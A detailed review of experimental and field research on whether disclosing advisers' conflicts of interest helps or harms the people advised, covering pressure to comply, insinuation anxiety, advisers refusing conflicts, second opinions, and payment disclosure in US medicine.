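A receiver may correctly judge that advice is bad and still follow it, because refusing it is hard, often because she has to do so to the adviser's face. The coin-jar experiment left this difficulty out. Its advice sheets were shuffled, so a receiver who ignored a suggestion disappointed nobody in particular. But when a broker sitting across a desk from his client tells her that he earns a commission if she buys, they both know that a refusal will cost him money. Refusing may also suggest that she thinks the money has swayed him. Her reluctance to refuse for these reasons is called pressure to comply.

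Disclosure can make a client trust advice less but follow it more. Suppose she thinks the fund her broker recommends will cost her $40 more than a cheaper one. Without disclosure, she would pay $30 to avoid the awkwardness of saying no, so she refuses. If the broker discloses a conflict of interest, she trusts the broker less and puts the extra cost at $60, but refusing now feels so awkward that she would pay $80 to avoid it. She buys the fund, although she thinks less of it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reported six experiments in which many people behaved like this client.

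### A warning that works as a request

A regulator wants a disclosure to warn the client that her adviser gains if she follows the advice. She may instead take it as a request to help the adviser by following it. Sah and colleagues call the resulting pressure to comply the panhandler effect, because people often give to a beggar who asks them directly, even though they would have crossed the street to avoid being asked.

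Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, measured what people will pay to avoid such a situation. In their first study, 40 students each decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous stranger. Before telling the stranger anything, the experimenters offered each student $9 to leave. If the student accepted, the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share.

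Eleven of the 40 students took the $9 and left. If only the money mattered, none would have, since a selfish student could keep all $10 and a generous one could keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Leaving makes sense for someone who doesn't want to disappoint a person who expects a share. In a second study, some students played a version in which the stranger would never know where any gift had come from, and only one of them paid to leave. Dana and colleagues conclude that people often give to avoid violating others' expectations rather than out of concern for others' welfare. A client who has just heard a disclosure cannot leave quietly, because her broker knows that she knows what he stands to gain.

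### The first die-roll experiment

Sah and colleagues recruited 240 members of the public at a research truck in Pittsburgh and randomly made half of them advisers and half receivers. Each receiver chose between two lotteries, A and B, then rolled a die for one of six prizes. Three of the prizes in each lottery were vouchers, worth $30 in total in A and $15 in B, and the rest were chocolate bars and soft drinks. In a pilot study, 98% of people preferred A. Choosing B cost a receiver an average of $2.50 in vouchers.

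The adviser wrote his recommendation and reasons on a form that listed all the prizes, so the stranger he was advising could see which lottery was better. He then came out of the truck, handed her the form, and watched her mark her choice.

In 27 pairs, the adviser got his own roll whichever die the receiver chose. In the other 93, he got one only if she chose die B, and he could then roll for either set of prizes. The experimenters told 52 of these 93 advisers not to mention their incentive. The other 41 had to copy out a statement of their incentive that ended, "so it is in my interest that you choose die B."

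Without a conflict, 93% of advisers recommended A and 93% of receivers chose it. The table shows the results with a conflict. The ratings run from 1 to 5 and come from receivers whose adviser recommended B.

| Outcome | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who recommended B | 77% | 88% | .18 |
| Receivers who chose B | 42% | 76% | .001 |
| Receivers who chose B when advised to | 53% | 81% | .01 |
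| "My advisor prioritized my best interests" | 3.35 | 2.86 | .02 |
| Wanted to help the adviser | 3.03 | 3.44 | .04 |
| Uncomfortable turning down the advice | 2.57 | 3.14 | .02 |
| Pleased with her choice | 3.82 | 3.49 | .04 |

The difference in the advisers' recommendations could easily be due to chance. Even if it were real, it would explain only about 5 of the 33 percentage points by which disclosure raised the share of receivers choosing B. The rest came from receivers following bad advice more often.

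Receivers' ratings suggest that they helped advisers reluctantly rather than to reward their candour, since they rated those who disclosed as no more honest than those who didn't. The two measures of pressure statistically accounted for much of the effect of disclosure on receivers' choices. But receivers gave these ratings after choosing, and someone who has just picked the worse lottery may say she wanted to help to explain her choice. Later experiments that varied the pressure itself provide better evidence.

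Advisers who had disclosed a conflict also thought the people they advised were more uncomfortable about refusing and more eager to help. An adviser who notices this pressure could start using disclosure as a sales technique.

When a receiver chose B, her adviser could privately choose a lottery for himself. Of the advisers who had disclosed, 62% took A, compared with 33% of those who had not. Sah and colleagues suggest that the advisers who had not disclosed were trying to persuade themselves that they had not misled anyone. This is some evidence for moral licensing, but the difference was only just significant (p = .045), and a similar difference in the next experiment was not.

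### Larger prizes and better-informed advisers

The second experiment, with 62 pairs of mostly students, raised the top prize to a $50 voucher and the average cost of choosing B to $5. Without disclosure, only 36% of receivers followed advice to choose B, which makes sense because the mistake now cost more. With disclosure, 82% did, almost the same share as in the first experiment.

In the last of the six experiments, each lottery included a mystery prize that only the adviser knew about. Disclosure raised compliance with advice to choose B from 64% to 87%. However, the adviser knew only slightly more than the receiver, who could see the other five prizes in each lottery. The mystery prize was one Twix bar in one lottery and two in the other. The evidence that pressure caused the increase was also weaker. Receivers who heard a disclosure felt more pressure to help, but among those advised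 to choose B, that pressure did not significantly account for their choices.

Four of the six experiments compared disclosure with no disclosure. In three of them, advisers who disclosed recommended B slightly more often, and in the fourth they recommended it less often (64% compared with 76%). None of these differences was significant.

### Four changes that reduce the pressure

In the third, fourth and fifth experiments, Sah and colleagues varied who disclosed the conflict, whether the adviser knew the receiver had heard about it, and whether he was present when she decided. The table shows the share of receivers who chose B when their adviser recommended it. The middle column is for receivers who heard the disclosure from the adviser and chose in front of him.

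| Change | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| An outside source disclosed the conflict (experiment 3) | 84% | 52% |
| An outside source disclosed it, and the adviser knew (experiment 4) | 92% | 72% |
| An outside source disclosed it, and the adviser did not know (experiment 4) | 92% | 47% |
| The receiver could change her mind after the adviser left (experiment 5) | 88% | 50% |
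| The receiver made her only decision after the adviser left (experiment 5) | 88% | 59% |

In the third experiment, the outside source was a note from the experimenters on the back of the receivers' instructions. It explained the adviser's incentive and asked receivers not to mention it to the adviser. These receivers trusted the advice about as little as those who heard of the conflict from the adviser, but they felt less pressure to follow it. This is good evidence against simple generosity as the explanation, since both groups knew that choosing B would help the adviser.

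The note did not make clear whether the adviser knew about it. The fourth experiment, with 126 pairs, separated two possible reasons why it had worked. One group's note said that the adviser knew the receiver had this information, making the conflict common knowledge between them, while another group's note said that he didn't know. Compliance fell from 92% to 72% when the information came from the note instead of the adviser, and to 47% when he also didn't know she had it. Both drops were significant. Receivers in the two groups with notes reported about the same pressure, so the evidence for the effect of the adviser's awareness comes only from their choices.

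In the fifth experiment, the adviser's reward was a $5 voucher emailed some days later, so he could leave before the receiver made her final decision. Some receivers chose in front of him and could change their choice after he left. With disclosure, 88% of those advised to choose B did so at first, but 43% of these then switched to A. Without disclosure, 28% chose B and nobody switched. Receivers knew in advance that they could change their choice, so some may have agreed in front of the adviser while already planning to switch.

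Among other receivers, who made their only decision in private, disclosure still raised compliance from 15% to 59%. Sah and colleagues attribute this to pressure that lingers after the adviser has gone. The adviser would also eventually learn the receiver's choice from whether his voucher arrived. Some receivers may also have complied out of kindness. If the lotteries differed by about as much as in the first experiment, a receiver gave up around $2.50 on average to get her adviser $5, which some people would consider a fair trade even if nobody was watching.

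None of the four changes clearly made receivers more resistant to bad advice than they would have been without disclosure. The third and fourth experiments had no group without disclosure, but their lowest compliance rates, 52% and 47%, are close to the 53% of receivers who followed undisclosed bad advice in the first experiment. In the fifth, compliance remained higher with disclosure than without it. One likely reason is that these receivers could already see that A was better, so learning about the conflict gave them little useful information.

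The changes are still worth making where disclosure will happen anyway. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that doctors should give patients time to think at home before asking them to decide about joining a clinical trial. Sah and colleagues add that clients should have a convenient, impersonal way to say no.

### When refusing sounds like an accusation

Suppose the patient declines to join the trial. If her doctor has disclosed nothing, he can assume that she dislikes risk or is happy with her current drug. If he has just told her that he gains when patients join, he may take her refusal to mean that she thinks he is corrupt. Loewenstein and colleagues call the fear of giving this impression insinuation anxiety.

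The fear of insulting an adviser differs from the panhandler effect, in which the person advised does not want to seem unhelpful. A customer who hears that a car salesman is one sale short of his quota may feel sorry for him, but she does not insult him by refusing, because everyone expects salesmen to look after themselves. A patient whose doctor discloses a financial interest probably feels no duty to raise the doctor's income, but she may hate to suggest that money affects his judgment.

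The same researchers later tested for this fear in four experiments. In the first three, people imagined being patients and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they worried that the doctor would take a refusal as a sign they thought he was biased, how much they trusted him, and how likely they were to follow his advice. Each cell in the table gives the average rating without disclosure, then with it.

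| What the doctor disclosed | Fear of seeming to accuse him | Trust | Likelihood of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fee for referring patients to a drug trial | 2.41, 3.13 | 4.02, 3.68 | 3.48, 3.30 |
| Payment for a colonoscopy, or a stake in a surgery centre | 2.28, 2.73 | 3.91, 3.41 | 3.73, 3.14 |
| A strong career interest in filling a trial | 1.98, 2.37 | 3.63, 3.17 | 3.01, 2.51 |

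In all three experiments, disclosure made people more afraid of seeming to accuse the doctor. It did not increase their wish to help him in either of the two that measured it, so the two kinds of pressure seem to be distinct. In the second experiment, telling people that the law required the doctor to disclose made little difference. The fear rose less when the information came from the clinic's director on a sheet of paper than after an ordinary disclosure by the doctor, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .09). In the third, the fear fell and trust rose when the doctor said he had nothing to gain.

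But disclosure had no significant effect on whether these imaginary patients followed the advice in the first experiment, and it made them less likely to follow it in the other two. The researchers suspect that people who only imagine a consultation underestimate how uncomfortable it would be to refuse.

The researchers ran the fourth experiment face to face, with 253 passengers on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man working for them offered each passenger $5 to complete a short survey. Afterwards, the passenger could take the $5 or enter a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, with an average of $4.72. When the man made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he also mentioned that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% did. In another group he mentioned a risk instead of the bonus, and 17% chose the lottery, so the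 extra conversation does not explain the increase.

Almost all of the effect came from women. Disclosure raised the share of women who took the lottery from 15% to 47%, while the share of men went from 32% to 29%. The researchers had not predicted this, and there were only 46 men in the two groups, so the difference between the sexes needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The ferry experiment also leaves the cause uncertain. Among women, disclosure increased both the fear of seeming to accuse the man and the pressure to help him, so either could have produced the extra compliance. In the medical scenarios, disclosure increased the fear but not the pressure or compliance. There is good evidence that disclosure makes people worry about seeming to accuse their adviser, but much less evidence that this worry alone makes them follow the advice.

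### How far the results reach

Giving in cost people little in all these experiments, a few dollars on average in the die-roll experiments and 28 cents on the ferry. Many people would pay that to avoid an awkward moment, but they might put up with much more awkwardness to avoid an operation or a bad pension.

Sah and colleagues reply that larger prizes did not weaken the effect, and that advisers with more to gain would also push harder. They note that people's choices in simple sharing games mostly change little when the sums grow from $10 to $100, though some bargaining experiments have found that higher stakes matter. But their own comparison raised the average cost from $2.50 to only $5, so it provides little evidence about decisions worth thousands of dollars.

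The wording of the disclosure may matter as well. The advisers wrote by hand that it was in their interest for the receiver to choose B, which comes close to asking for a favour. A sentence about commissions deep in a brochure would probably create much less pressure. It is also unclear how much pressure people would feel if the advice came from a website or an AI system.

Sah and colleagues expect people to feel more pressure to accept advice in a continuing relationship than from a stranger, because refusing could damage the relationship. That is plausible, but a client who expects to see her adviser again also has more to gain from finding a better one.

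Most of the die-roll receivers also knew as much as their advisers. Their compliance is striking because they could see that the lottery they took was worse. But because they could judge the lotteries themselves, they also had little use for the disclosure. A client who cannot compare two funds herself has more reason to change her decision when she learns about a commission, and her loss of trust might then outweigh the pressure to comply.

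Ismayilov and Potters found that receivers mistrusted advice about as often with disclosure as without it, but their receivers could not tell whether following the advice meant making a sacrifice for the adviser.

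## When disclosure does help

In most of the experiments so far, the adviser could not give up the conflict and the receiver could not turn to anyone else. Real advisers and clients often have more choice. A doctor can refuse a drug company's gifts, and a patient can ask another doctor. Disclosure has much better results in experiments that allow such choices.

### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

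Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first tested advisers who could not avoid a conflict of interest. Each of 97 advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled in. A receiver saw only nine of the dots, got the adviser's recommendation, and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the true number. The adviser earned $5 if the receiver's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

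Disclosure backfired again. Advisers overstated the number by 29 on average without disclosure and by 92 with it. Receivers' estimates were 14 too high without disclosure and 100 too high with it. Both increases were clearly significant. The warned receivers said they trusted the advice less, but on average they did not discount it at all. These advisers also knew the exact number, so they could not tell themselves they were just being optimistic. Disclosure can evidently increase exaggeration even when the facts are unambiguous.

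In the second experiment, 101 new advisers chose between earning $5 if the receiver's estimate was within 10 of the truth and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. The first option removed the conflict. The third experiment repeated this with 248 alumni of an American university as advisers and added a group who could decide whether to disclose. If an adviser in this group chose not to, the receiver learned of that choice.

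| Average or share | No disclosure (experiment 2) | Mandatory (experiment 2) | No disclosure (experiment 3) | Mandatory (experiment 3) | Voluntary (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Overstatement, in dots | 62 | 8 | 57 | 23 | 32 |
| Receivers within 10 dots | 14% | 35% | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| Receiver's pay | $0.71 | $1.73 | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

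These improvements were significant, except that the fall in exaggeration with voluntary disclosure was marginal (p = .07).

Advice improved because fewer advisers had a conflict. In the third experiment, advisers who accepted a conflict overstated the number by about 140 dots whether or not they had to disclose it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel entitled to mislead when they can't avoid a conflict, but not when they chose it. That may be right, but the pay rule also gave these advisers no reason to go far beyond 100, so disclosure was unlikely to make their advice much worse.

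Most advisers who refused the conflict gave only ethical reasons, 74% of them in the second experiment and 56% in the third. But disclosure seems to have added a financial motive. In the third experiment, 20% of those who refused mentioned money when there was no disclosure, compared with 44% when it was mandatory and 60% when it was voluntary. Mandatory disclosure did narrow the gap in earnings. Without disclosure, advisers who accepted the conflict earned $5.52 on average and those who refused earned $2.11. With mandatory disclosure, the averages were $4.29 and $2.93, and the difference was no longer significant.

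In the voluntary group, all 65 advisers who refused the conflict disclosed their choice, as did 11 of the 20 who accepted it. In theory, voluntary disclosure can work as well as mandatory disclosure because receivers assume the worst about an adviser who keeps quiet. But in this experiment, the experimenters told receivers when an adviser had not disclosed. Sah and Loewenstein cite research on films that studios do not show to critics before release. These films earn more than films with bad reviews because some filmgoers do not take the missing reviews as a bad sign.

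Refusing the conflict was also easy in these experiments, since the honest alternative still paid up to $5. A broker who lives on commission might have to change jobs to avoid a conflict. Cain adds that advisers may avoid triggering a disclosure rule without avoiding the conflict itself, even when this leaves them worse off. A doctor could, for example, swap a payment that the rule covers for one that it doesn't.

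### When advisers learn what they can get away with

Kartal and Tremewan (2016), in *An offer you can refuse*, studied a similar choice at the University of Vienna, but over 40 rounds. A receiver chose between options L and R. L was the right choice 40% of the time and R 60%, and only the adviser knew which was right. A third party that always wanted R offered to pay the adviser for recommending it. Taking the payment was not necessarily dishonest, since R might be the right choice.

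The receiver earned 10 points for the right choice and 5 for the wrong one. The adviser earned 6 points if the receiver followed his advice and 1 point for recommending the right option. The payment was worth 5 points when option L was right and 2 when R was right.

If the receiver can't see whether he took the payment, a self-interested adviser always takes it and recommends R, so his advice tells her nothing. Disclosure makes honest advice possible, but only if enough receivers distrust advisers who took the payment. Suppose L is right. The adviser earns 7 points by refusing the payment and recommending L, provided the receiver follows him. If he takes the payment and she follows him with probability q, he can expect

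5 + 6q

Refusing is therefore better only if q is below one-third. When R is right, taking the payment gives him 3 + 6q, and refusing is better if q is below two-thirds.

Each group had 72 students, who changed partners every round and switched roles halfway through. When L was right, receivers chose it 46% of the time with mandatory disclosure and 30% without disclosure (p = .008). When R was right, they chose it 76% of the time with disclosure and 79% without, not a significant difference. If the two cases are weighted by how often they should occur, receivers were right about 64% of the time with disclosure and 59% without. The gain is modest, considering that a receiver who ignored all advice and always chose R would have been right 60% of the time.

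The effect on advisers also faded. When L was right, 66% of advisers took the payment in the first 20 rounds with disclosure, compared with 78% without it. In the last 20 rounds the figures were 68% and 75%, and the difference was no longer significant. The effect probably faded because receivers were too trusting. About 73% of their decisions would have followed an adviser who had taken the payment, which is above both thresholds, so refusing it was not profitable. Advisers who had taken the payment and still been believed were more likely to take it again.

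Voluntary disclosure was less effective, and its benefit over no disclosure was only marginally significant. About 86% of the advisers who kept quiet had taken the payment and recommended R, yet receivers were willing to follow a silent adviser's recommendation of R 56% of the time. In further sessions, Kartal and Tremewan set the payment at 4 points whichever option was right, and mandatory disclosure then had no significant effect on receivers' decisions.

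The Pittsburgh and alumni advisers in the dot experiments each made only one decision, so they never learned whether receivers would punish a conflict. That may be why disclosure helped so much more there. Real advisers see many clients, as the Vienna students did, and can learn how little they lose by disclosing a conflict.

### A second adviser without a conflict

A receiver who has a second adviser does not need to work out how biased the first one is. Robertson tested this in his online coin-jar study, with 743 participants in 12 groups and a $100 prize for accuracy.

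Three groups repeated the conditions of the original coin-jar experiment, and their average errors were close to the original ones. They missed by $3.56 when the adviser had aligned pay (originally $3.41), by $4.85 with an undisclosed conflict ($4.52) and by $6.49 with a disclosed one ($6.20). These results are good support for the finding that receivers fail to adjust for more exaggerated advice. Robertson reused the advice from the original experiment, including the extra exaggeration, so the results are not evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate.

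The table ranks ten of the groups by their average error, again measured against what well-informed advisers with aligned pay privately believed. Two other groups, which also learned the average size of the bias, had average errors of $6.74 and $6.95.

| Advice received | What receivers learned about advisers' pay | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, then unbiased | One conflicted, one aligned | $2.75 |
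| Unbiased, then biased | One aligned, one conflicted | $3.56 |
| Unbiased | Aligned | $3.56 |
| Biased and unbiased | Nothing | $3.97 |
| Unbiased | Nothing | $4.71 |
| Unbiased | Conflicted | $4.77 |
| Biased | Nothing | $4.85 |
| Biased | Conflicted (stated before the advice) | $6.25 |
| Biased | Conflicted (stated after the advice) | $6.49 |
| None | Not applicable | $9.76 |

Every group that got unbiased advice did better than every group that did not, though sometimes only slightly. Robertson concludes that access to an unbiased adviser mattered more than anything else he tested.

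When people had two advisers, only one of them conflicted, disclosure reduced the average error from $3.97 to $2.75 (p = .02), even though the conflicted adviser's figures were more inflated. When the only adviser was conflicted, disclosure raised the error from $4.85 to $6.49. According to Deck and Tracy, Cain and colleagues similarly found in 2011 that people discounted a conflicted adviser's figure if a second adviser had no conflict.

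The unbiased opinion was more useful when it came second. Adding it after disclosed, biased advice cut the average error from $6.49 to $2.75, while receivers who heard it first had an average error of $3.56 (p = .04 for the difference in order). Some American states already require older homeowners to consult an independent adviser before taking out a reverse mortgage, a loan against the value of their home.

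Changing when a single adviser discloses did much less. Stating the conflict before the advice made no significant difference over all six jars. On the first jar alone, it reduced the error from $5.63 to $4.57 (p = .04), perhaps because the inflated figure had less time to act as an anchor. But Robertson looked at the first jar separately only after finding no overall effect, and people who saw no disclosure did slightly better, with an error of $4.28.

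### When the conflict has not biased the advice

Robertson tested what a warning does when the conflict has not changed the advice. He gave one group unbiased advice and told them that the adviser earned more for high estimates. Their estimates missed by $4.77, compared with $3.56 for people told that the same advice came from someone paid for accuracy (p = .049). He infers that mandatory disclosure can hurt people whose conflicted advisers give them good advice, and recommends requiring disclosure only when there is evidence of actual bias.

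This comparison exaggerates the harm. Without a disclosure rule, an adviser with a conflict would normally say nothing about his pay rather than claim to be paid for accuracy. Participants who got unbiased advice and no information about pay missed by $4.71, so the warning added only about six cents to the other group's error.

Disclosure helped by reassuring participants whose advisers had no conflict. Learning that the adviser's pay was aligned with their interests reduced participants' error by $1.15 compared with learning nothing. Robertson's participants were apparently wary of a stranger's advice even when nobody had mentioned a conflict. A disclosure rule may therefore help unconflicted advisers and their clients by making it normal to talk about pay.

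### How much more the adviser knows

A warning may lead the person being advised to ignore the adviser and rely on her own judgment. Robertson argues that this does little harm when the adviser is no better informed than she is, and may do some good if the adviser is heavily biased. He suggests that stockbrokers who pick funds and estate agents who predict house prices may often have little advantage over their clients. Doctors usually have a large advantage over their patients, so a patient who ignores their advice could lose a lot.

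The argument is plausible, but Robertson did not test it by varying how much advisers knew. He estimated the knowledge gap in the coin task at 459%, meaning that unaided participants' errors were more than four times as large as the advisers'. That figure is too high because it divides the average size of participants' errors, $11.65, by a figure for advisers, $2.54, in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Treating the advisers' average error on each jar as a positive amount before averaging across jars gives $3.34, and a ratio of about 3.5.

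The coin task also made biased advice unusually useful. People with no adviser guessed $7.19 on average, against a benchmark of $15.68, while the inflated advice averaged $24.16. Someone who split the difference between their own guess and the advice would, on average, have been almost exactly right. Inflated advice will be much less useful to clients whose own guesses already lean the same way as the adviser's bias, as a nervous patient's might lean towards surgery.

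### Knowing when to ask someone else

Robertson's participants got the second opinion free, without having to ask for it. In ordinary life, a client has to realise that she needs one, find another adviser and probably pay for it.

After each estimate, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Individuals' confidence had essentially no relation to their accuracy, but across the 12 groups, those with larger errors tended to be more confident (a correlation of .71). People with no adviser made the largest errors and were the most confident, at 6.07. The group with two advisers and full disclosure, in the more helpful order, made the smallest errors and was the least confident, at 4.69.

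One explanation is that good advice was far above people's own guesses and made them doubt themselves. Coins are also familiar, so people may have overrated their ability to value them, and they might be quicker to recognise their ignorance about surgery or pensions. Robertson did not let participants buy advice, so their confidence is only an indirect measure of whether they would seek help. Still, people who feel most confident without an adviser are unlikely to look for one.

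### Sanctions and experience

Disclosure may also work better if clients can punish advisers who mislead them. In an experiment with pairs of investors and financial advisers, Church and Kuang found that investors were better off when conflicts were disclosed and they could sanction their advisers, even though doing so cost them money. The threat of a sanction gives advisers a reason to be honest, and investors who know about a conflict can better judge when to be suspicious.

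Deck and Tracy object that these sanctions were very severe for something meant to represent a kind of malpractice claim. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug made by a company that gives him gifts, although another drug would probably have been better. A lawsuit is unlikely to succeed if regulators have approved the prescribed drug for the patient's condition. Any sanction in the experiment was also certain to hit an adviser who had lied, so the results are better evidence about disclosure with reliable enforcement than about disclosure with an ordinary complaints procedure.

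The evidence on experience is harder to interpret. Ethical Systems' research guide, *Conflicts of Interest*, cites Koch and Schmidt's 2010 experiment as a sign that disclosure may work better for experienced receivers of advice. Kartal and Tremewan list the same experiment among those in which disclosure was ineffective or harmful. Both could be right if disclosure does harm at first and receivers gradually learn to adjust. But feedback in that experiment often exposed lies, so receivers may have learned that a particular adviser was a liar. That is much easier than learning how far to discount advice that might be honest.

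### Where reputation already restrains advisers

In Deck and Tracy's coin-jar market, 36 advisers and 36 receivers at Chapman University played 29 rounds. In each round, advisers saw photographs of two jars of coins and estimated the value of each. A receiver usually compared two advisers' star ratings, picked one adviser, read his estimates and chose a jar, whose value she could earn.

An adviser earned 75 cents each time a receiver picked him and another 50 cents if she then chose jar A. After choosing, the receiver learned what her jar was worth and roughly what the other was worth, then rated the adviser from one to five stars. One extra star over a rival made a receiver about 32 percentage points more likely to pick that adviser.

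Most jars appeared twice, once as A and once as B, so a biased adviser would value the same jar more highly when it was A. Without disclosure, advisers valued a jar 11 cents lower on average as A than as B, which is no sign of bias. When receivers knew about the bonus, advisers valued it 52 cents higher as A (p = .01). They did this partly by raising their estimates for jar A and partly by lowering those for jar B. Deck and Tracy describe this form of bias as difficult for receivers to detect.

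Receivers did not protect themselves either. Given the same two estimates, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose jar A when they knew the adviser would gain from that choice. This resembles the pressure to comply in the die-roll experiments, although here the adviser and receiver communicated through a computer. Receivers also rated advisers about the same with or without disclosure.

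Deck and Tracy conclude that reputation can deal with a conflict of interest and that disclosure can undo the benefit. Their evidence for the second claim is fairly weak. The p-value for the 52-cent bias rises to .10 once they adjust for each adviser having made many estimates. A direct comparison of the bias in the two groups, with the same adjustment, gives a p-value of about .09. The bias was also only about 3% of the value of an average jar.

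The first claim has a different problem, which is that every adviser in the experiment had a rating, so the experiment couldn't show how advisers would have behaved without one. They might have been honest anyway because 50 cents was too little to lie for. Deck and Tracy note that advisers earned most of their money by attracting clients, and that a larger conflict or poorer feedback might change the results. A regulator should still be wary of assuming that disclosure will add protection in a market where advisers already have good reasons to be honest.

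### What receivers still have to do

Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure works best when it changes advisers' behaviour, and that even naive receivers benefit if advisers avoid conflicts. Their third experiment only partly supports this. Mandatory disclosure raised receivers' average pay by $1.04. If it had changed only the share of advisers who accepted the conflict, the increase would have been about $0.37. The rest came from receivers whose advisers had refused the conflict. Of these receivers, 42% answered correctly when they did not know about the refusal, compared with 59% when they learned of it through mandatory disclosure. That difference could be due to chance (p is about .08), but the figure with voluntary disclosure was similar, at 63%.

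An adviser may refuse a conflict, or may give honest advice to protect a rating or avoid a sanction. Clients can benefit from either choice without knowing how to correct for bias. But both choices depend on what advisers expect clients to do. If clients follow paid advisers as readily as unpaid ones, as most did in Vienna, disclosure gives an adviser little financial reason to turn the money down. Ratings and sanctions require more from clients, who must notice bad advice before they can punish it.

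A second adviser helps only if the person receiving the advice uses the disclosure herself, but this takes much less skill than it would with a single conflicted adviser. She only has to prefer the adviser without a conflict, which Robertson's participants did well.

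## What happened when doctors and financial advisers had to disclose

Laboratory participants are strangers playing for a few dollars, whereas doctors and brokers have licences and careers to protect, and their patients and clients have much more to lose. Disclosure rules in medicine and finance let researchers check whether these differences matter. In one large trial, patients learned about payments to their doctors but did not change their behaviour. After a US database began to publish such payments, fewer doctors received them, but the largest payments continued. When insurance agents in India had to reveal their commission on one kind of policy, many recommended another kind.

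Unlike the coin-jar experiment, none of these studies followed biased advice from the adviser through to the receiver's decision. Most observed only the adviser or only the receiver, so they are better evidence of how people reacted to disclosure than of whether it left anyone better off.

### Patients who learned about their own doctor

Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, ran a randomised trial at a large American academic hospital in 2015 and 2016. It covered 1,903 outpatients whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Every patient got an appointment reminder letter, and the researchers randomly chose which letters would also disclose the doctor's financial conflicts of interest. Some disclosures explained the risks of financial relationships with industry, the benefits,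 or both.

Patients missed or cancelled appointments about equally often whether or not they received the disclosure. Of the 1,276 who attended an eligible appointment, 867 completed a survey afterwards. Those who had received a disclosure knew significantly more about their doctor's financial relationships, but did not trust the doctor or the hospital significantly more or less. Explaining the risks or benefits did not significantly affect any of the results.

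Enough patients took in the information in the letters to shift the survey results, and they still came to their appointments. The gain in knowledge rules out the simplest explanation for their attendance, that nobody read the letters.

Patients may still have taken the conflict into account, since someone can keep an appointment and be wary when the doctor suggests a new drug. Cancelling might also have meant a long wait to see another doctor, perhaps about a problem unrelated to the payments. The survey came after the appointment, so a reassuring consultation could have restored any trust the letter had damaged. Some patients may also have seen the payments as a sign of expertise and others as a sign of bias, leaving the average unchanged. The trial measured attendance, knowledge and trust, but not whether patients followed their doctors' advice or whether the advice was good.

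Rose and colleagues conclude that such letters educate patients but do not solve conflicts of interest if this depends on patients allowing for bias in their decisions. That is fair, but the result is also mildly reassuring, because critics worry that disclosure will scare patients away from doctors they need, and there was no sign of that here.

### Patients and the public database

Most patients never get such a letter and would have to look up their doctor on Open Payments, the federal website. A researcher who studied the site's effects told Healthcare Dive that patients' knowledge barely changed after it opened and that only about 3% to 4% had looked up their own doctors.

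Public disclosure was still associated with a 2.7% decline in people's trust in their own doctor, whether or not they knew that the doctor had received payments, according to Stanford Medicine's Scope (2019). Kanter and colleagues surveyed people before the federal disclosures began and again two years later. Relias Media puts the number surveyed both times at 1,388.

News stories about the payments may explain how the website affected trust when hardly anyone visited it. But losing trust regardless of what they know about their own doctor is a poor way for patients to discount advice. It is like discounting all advice equally, which makes patients too suspicious of doctors who take no money and may leave them too trusting of those who take a lot.

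### Which payments doctors gave up

Disclosure laws could still protect patients by changing what doctors do. Lexchin (2026) reviews the evidence in *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of American doctors receiving industry payments fell in every specialty. The total value of the payments stayed about the same, except in primary care, where it fell. Payments fell for doctors who received less than $50,000 a year but held steady or rose for those who received more. A more recent analysis of ten states found that payments for meals had fallen, but the pattern for travel was less clear.

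Other researchers have found the same split. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the federal law had little effect on the average payment but concentrated the money among fewer doctors. Chen and colleagues found in 2019 that payments in states that published them fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

This pattern would appear if doctors weighed each payment against the embarrassment of having it listed publicly. A doctor who dislikes being on the list as much as she would dislike losing $150 will turn down a $20 lunch but keep a $60,000 consulting contract. Companies may also have chosen to stop the small payments, since recording every meal is a nuisance and a few well-known consultants may be worth more to them. Payment records don't show which side decided to stop.

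Small gifts may matter more than their value suggests. In a study that Lexchin cites, doctors who had received meals worth $20 or less from a drug's maker prescribed that drug more often than alternatives of the same type. This held for all four types of drug in the study. The meals may not have caused the prescriptions, since sales representatives may prefer to visit doctors who already like their products. If they did, ending the meals would have removed some bias even though doctors still received most of the money.

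Two findings in the review could mean that disclosure makes doctors more comfortable with conflicts, but both have other possible explanations. Payments to doctors from 20 of the top-spending medical technology companies more than tripled in the first five years of Open Payments. There is no comparison group, so the increase may reflect new products or growing sales. At the annual meeting of American eye specialists, the share of participants declaring at least one financial relationship rose between 2008 and 2015, which Lexchin reads as a possible "permissive effect". But the meeting's disclosure requirements also increased over those years, which would produce more declarations even if nobody had formed a new relationship.

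### Did doctors prescribe differently?

The evidence on prescribing is thinner. An analysis of early state databases found very little switching from brand-name drugs to generic ones, and the little it found could have been due to chance. According to Lexchin, there is no evidence that Open Payments has changed prescribing. A national law is hard to evaluate because it applies to all the country's doctors from the same day, leaving no obvious comparison group.

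A Massachusetts disclosure law offers a better comparison, with more encouraging results. Guo and Sriram found in 2017 that the law had reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and cholesterol-lowering statins. However, Massachusetts restricted gifts to doctors at the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole reduction.

The fall affected generic drugs as well as branded ones. Companies mostly pay doctors to promote branded drugs, so if disclosure had only removed a bias towards those, prescriptions of generics should have risen as some patients switched to them. A fall in both suggests that doctors became more reluctant to prescribe these types of drug at all. That would benefit patients who didn't need the drugs but harm those who did.

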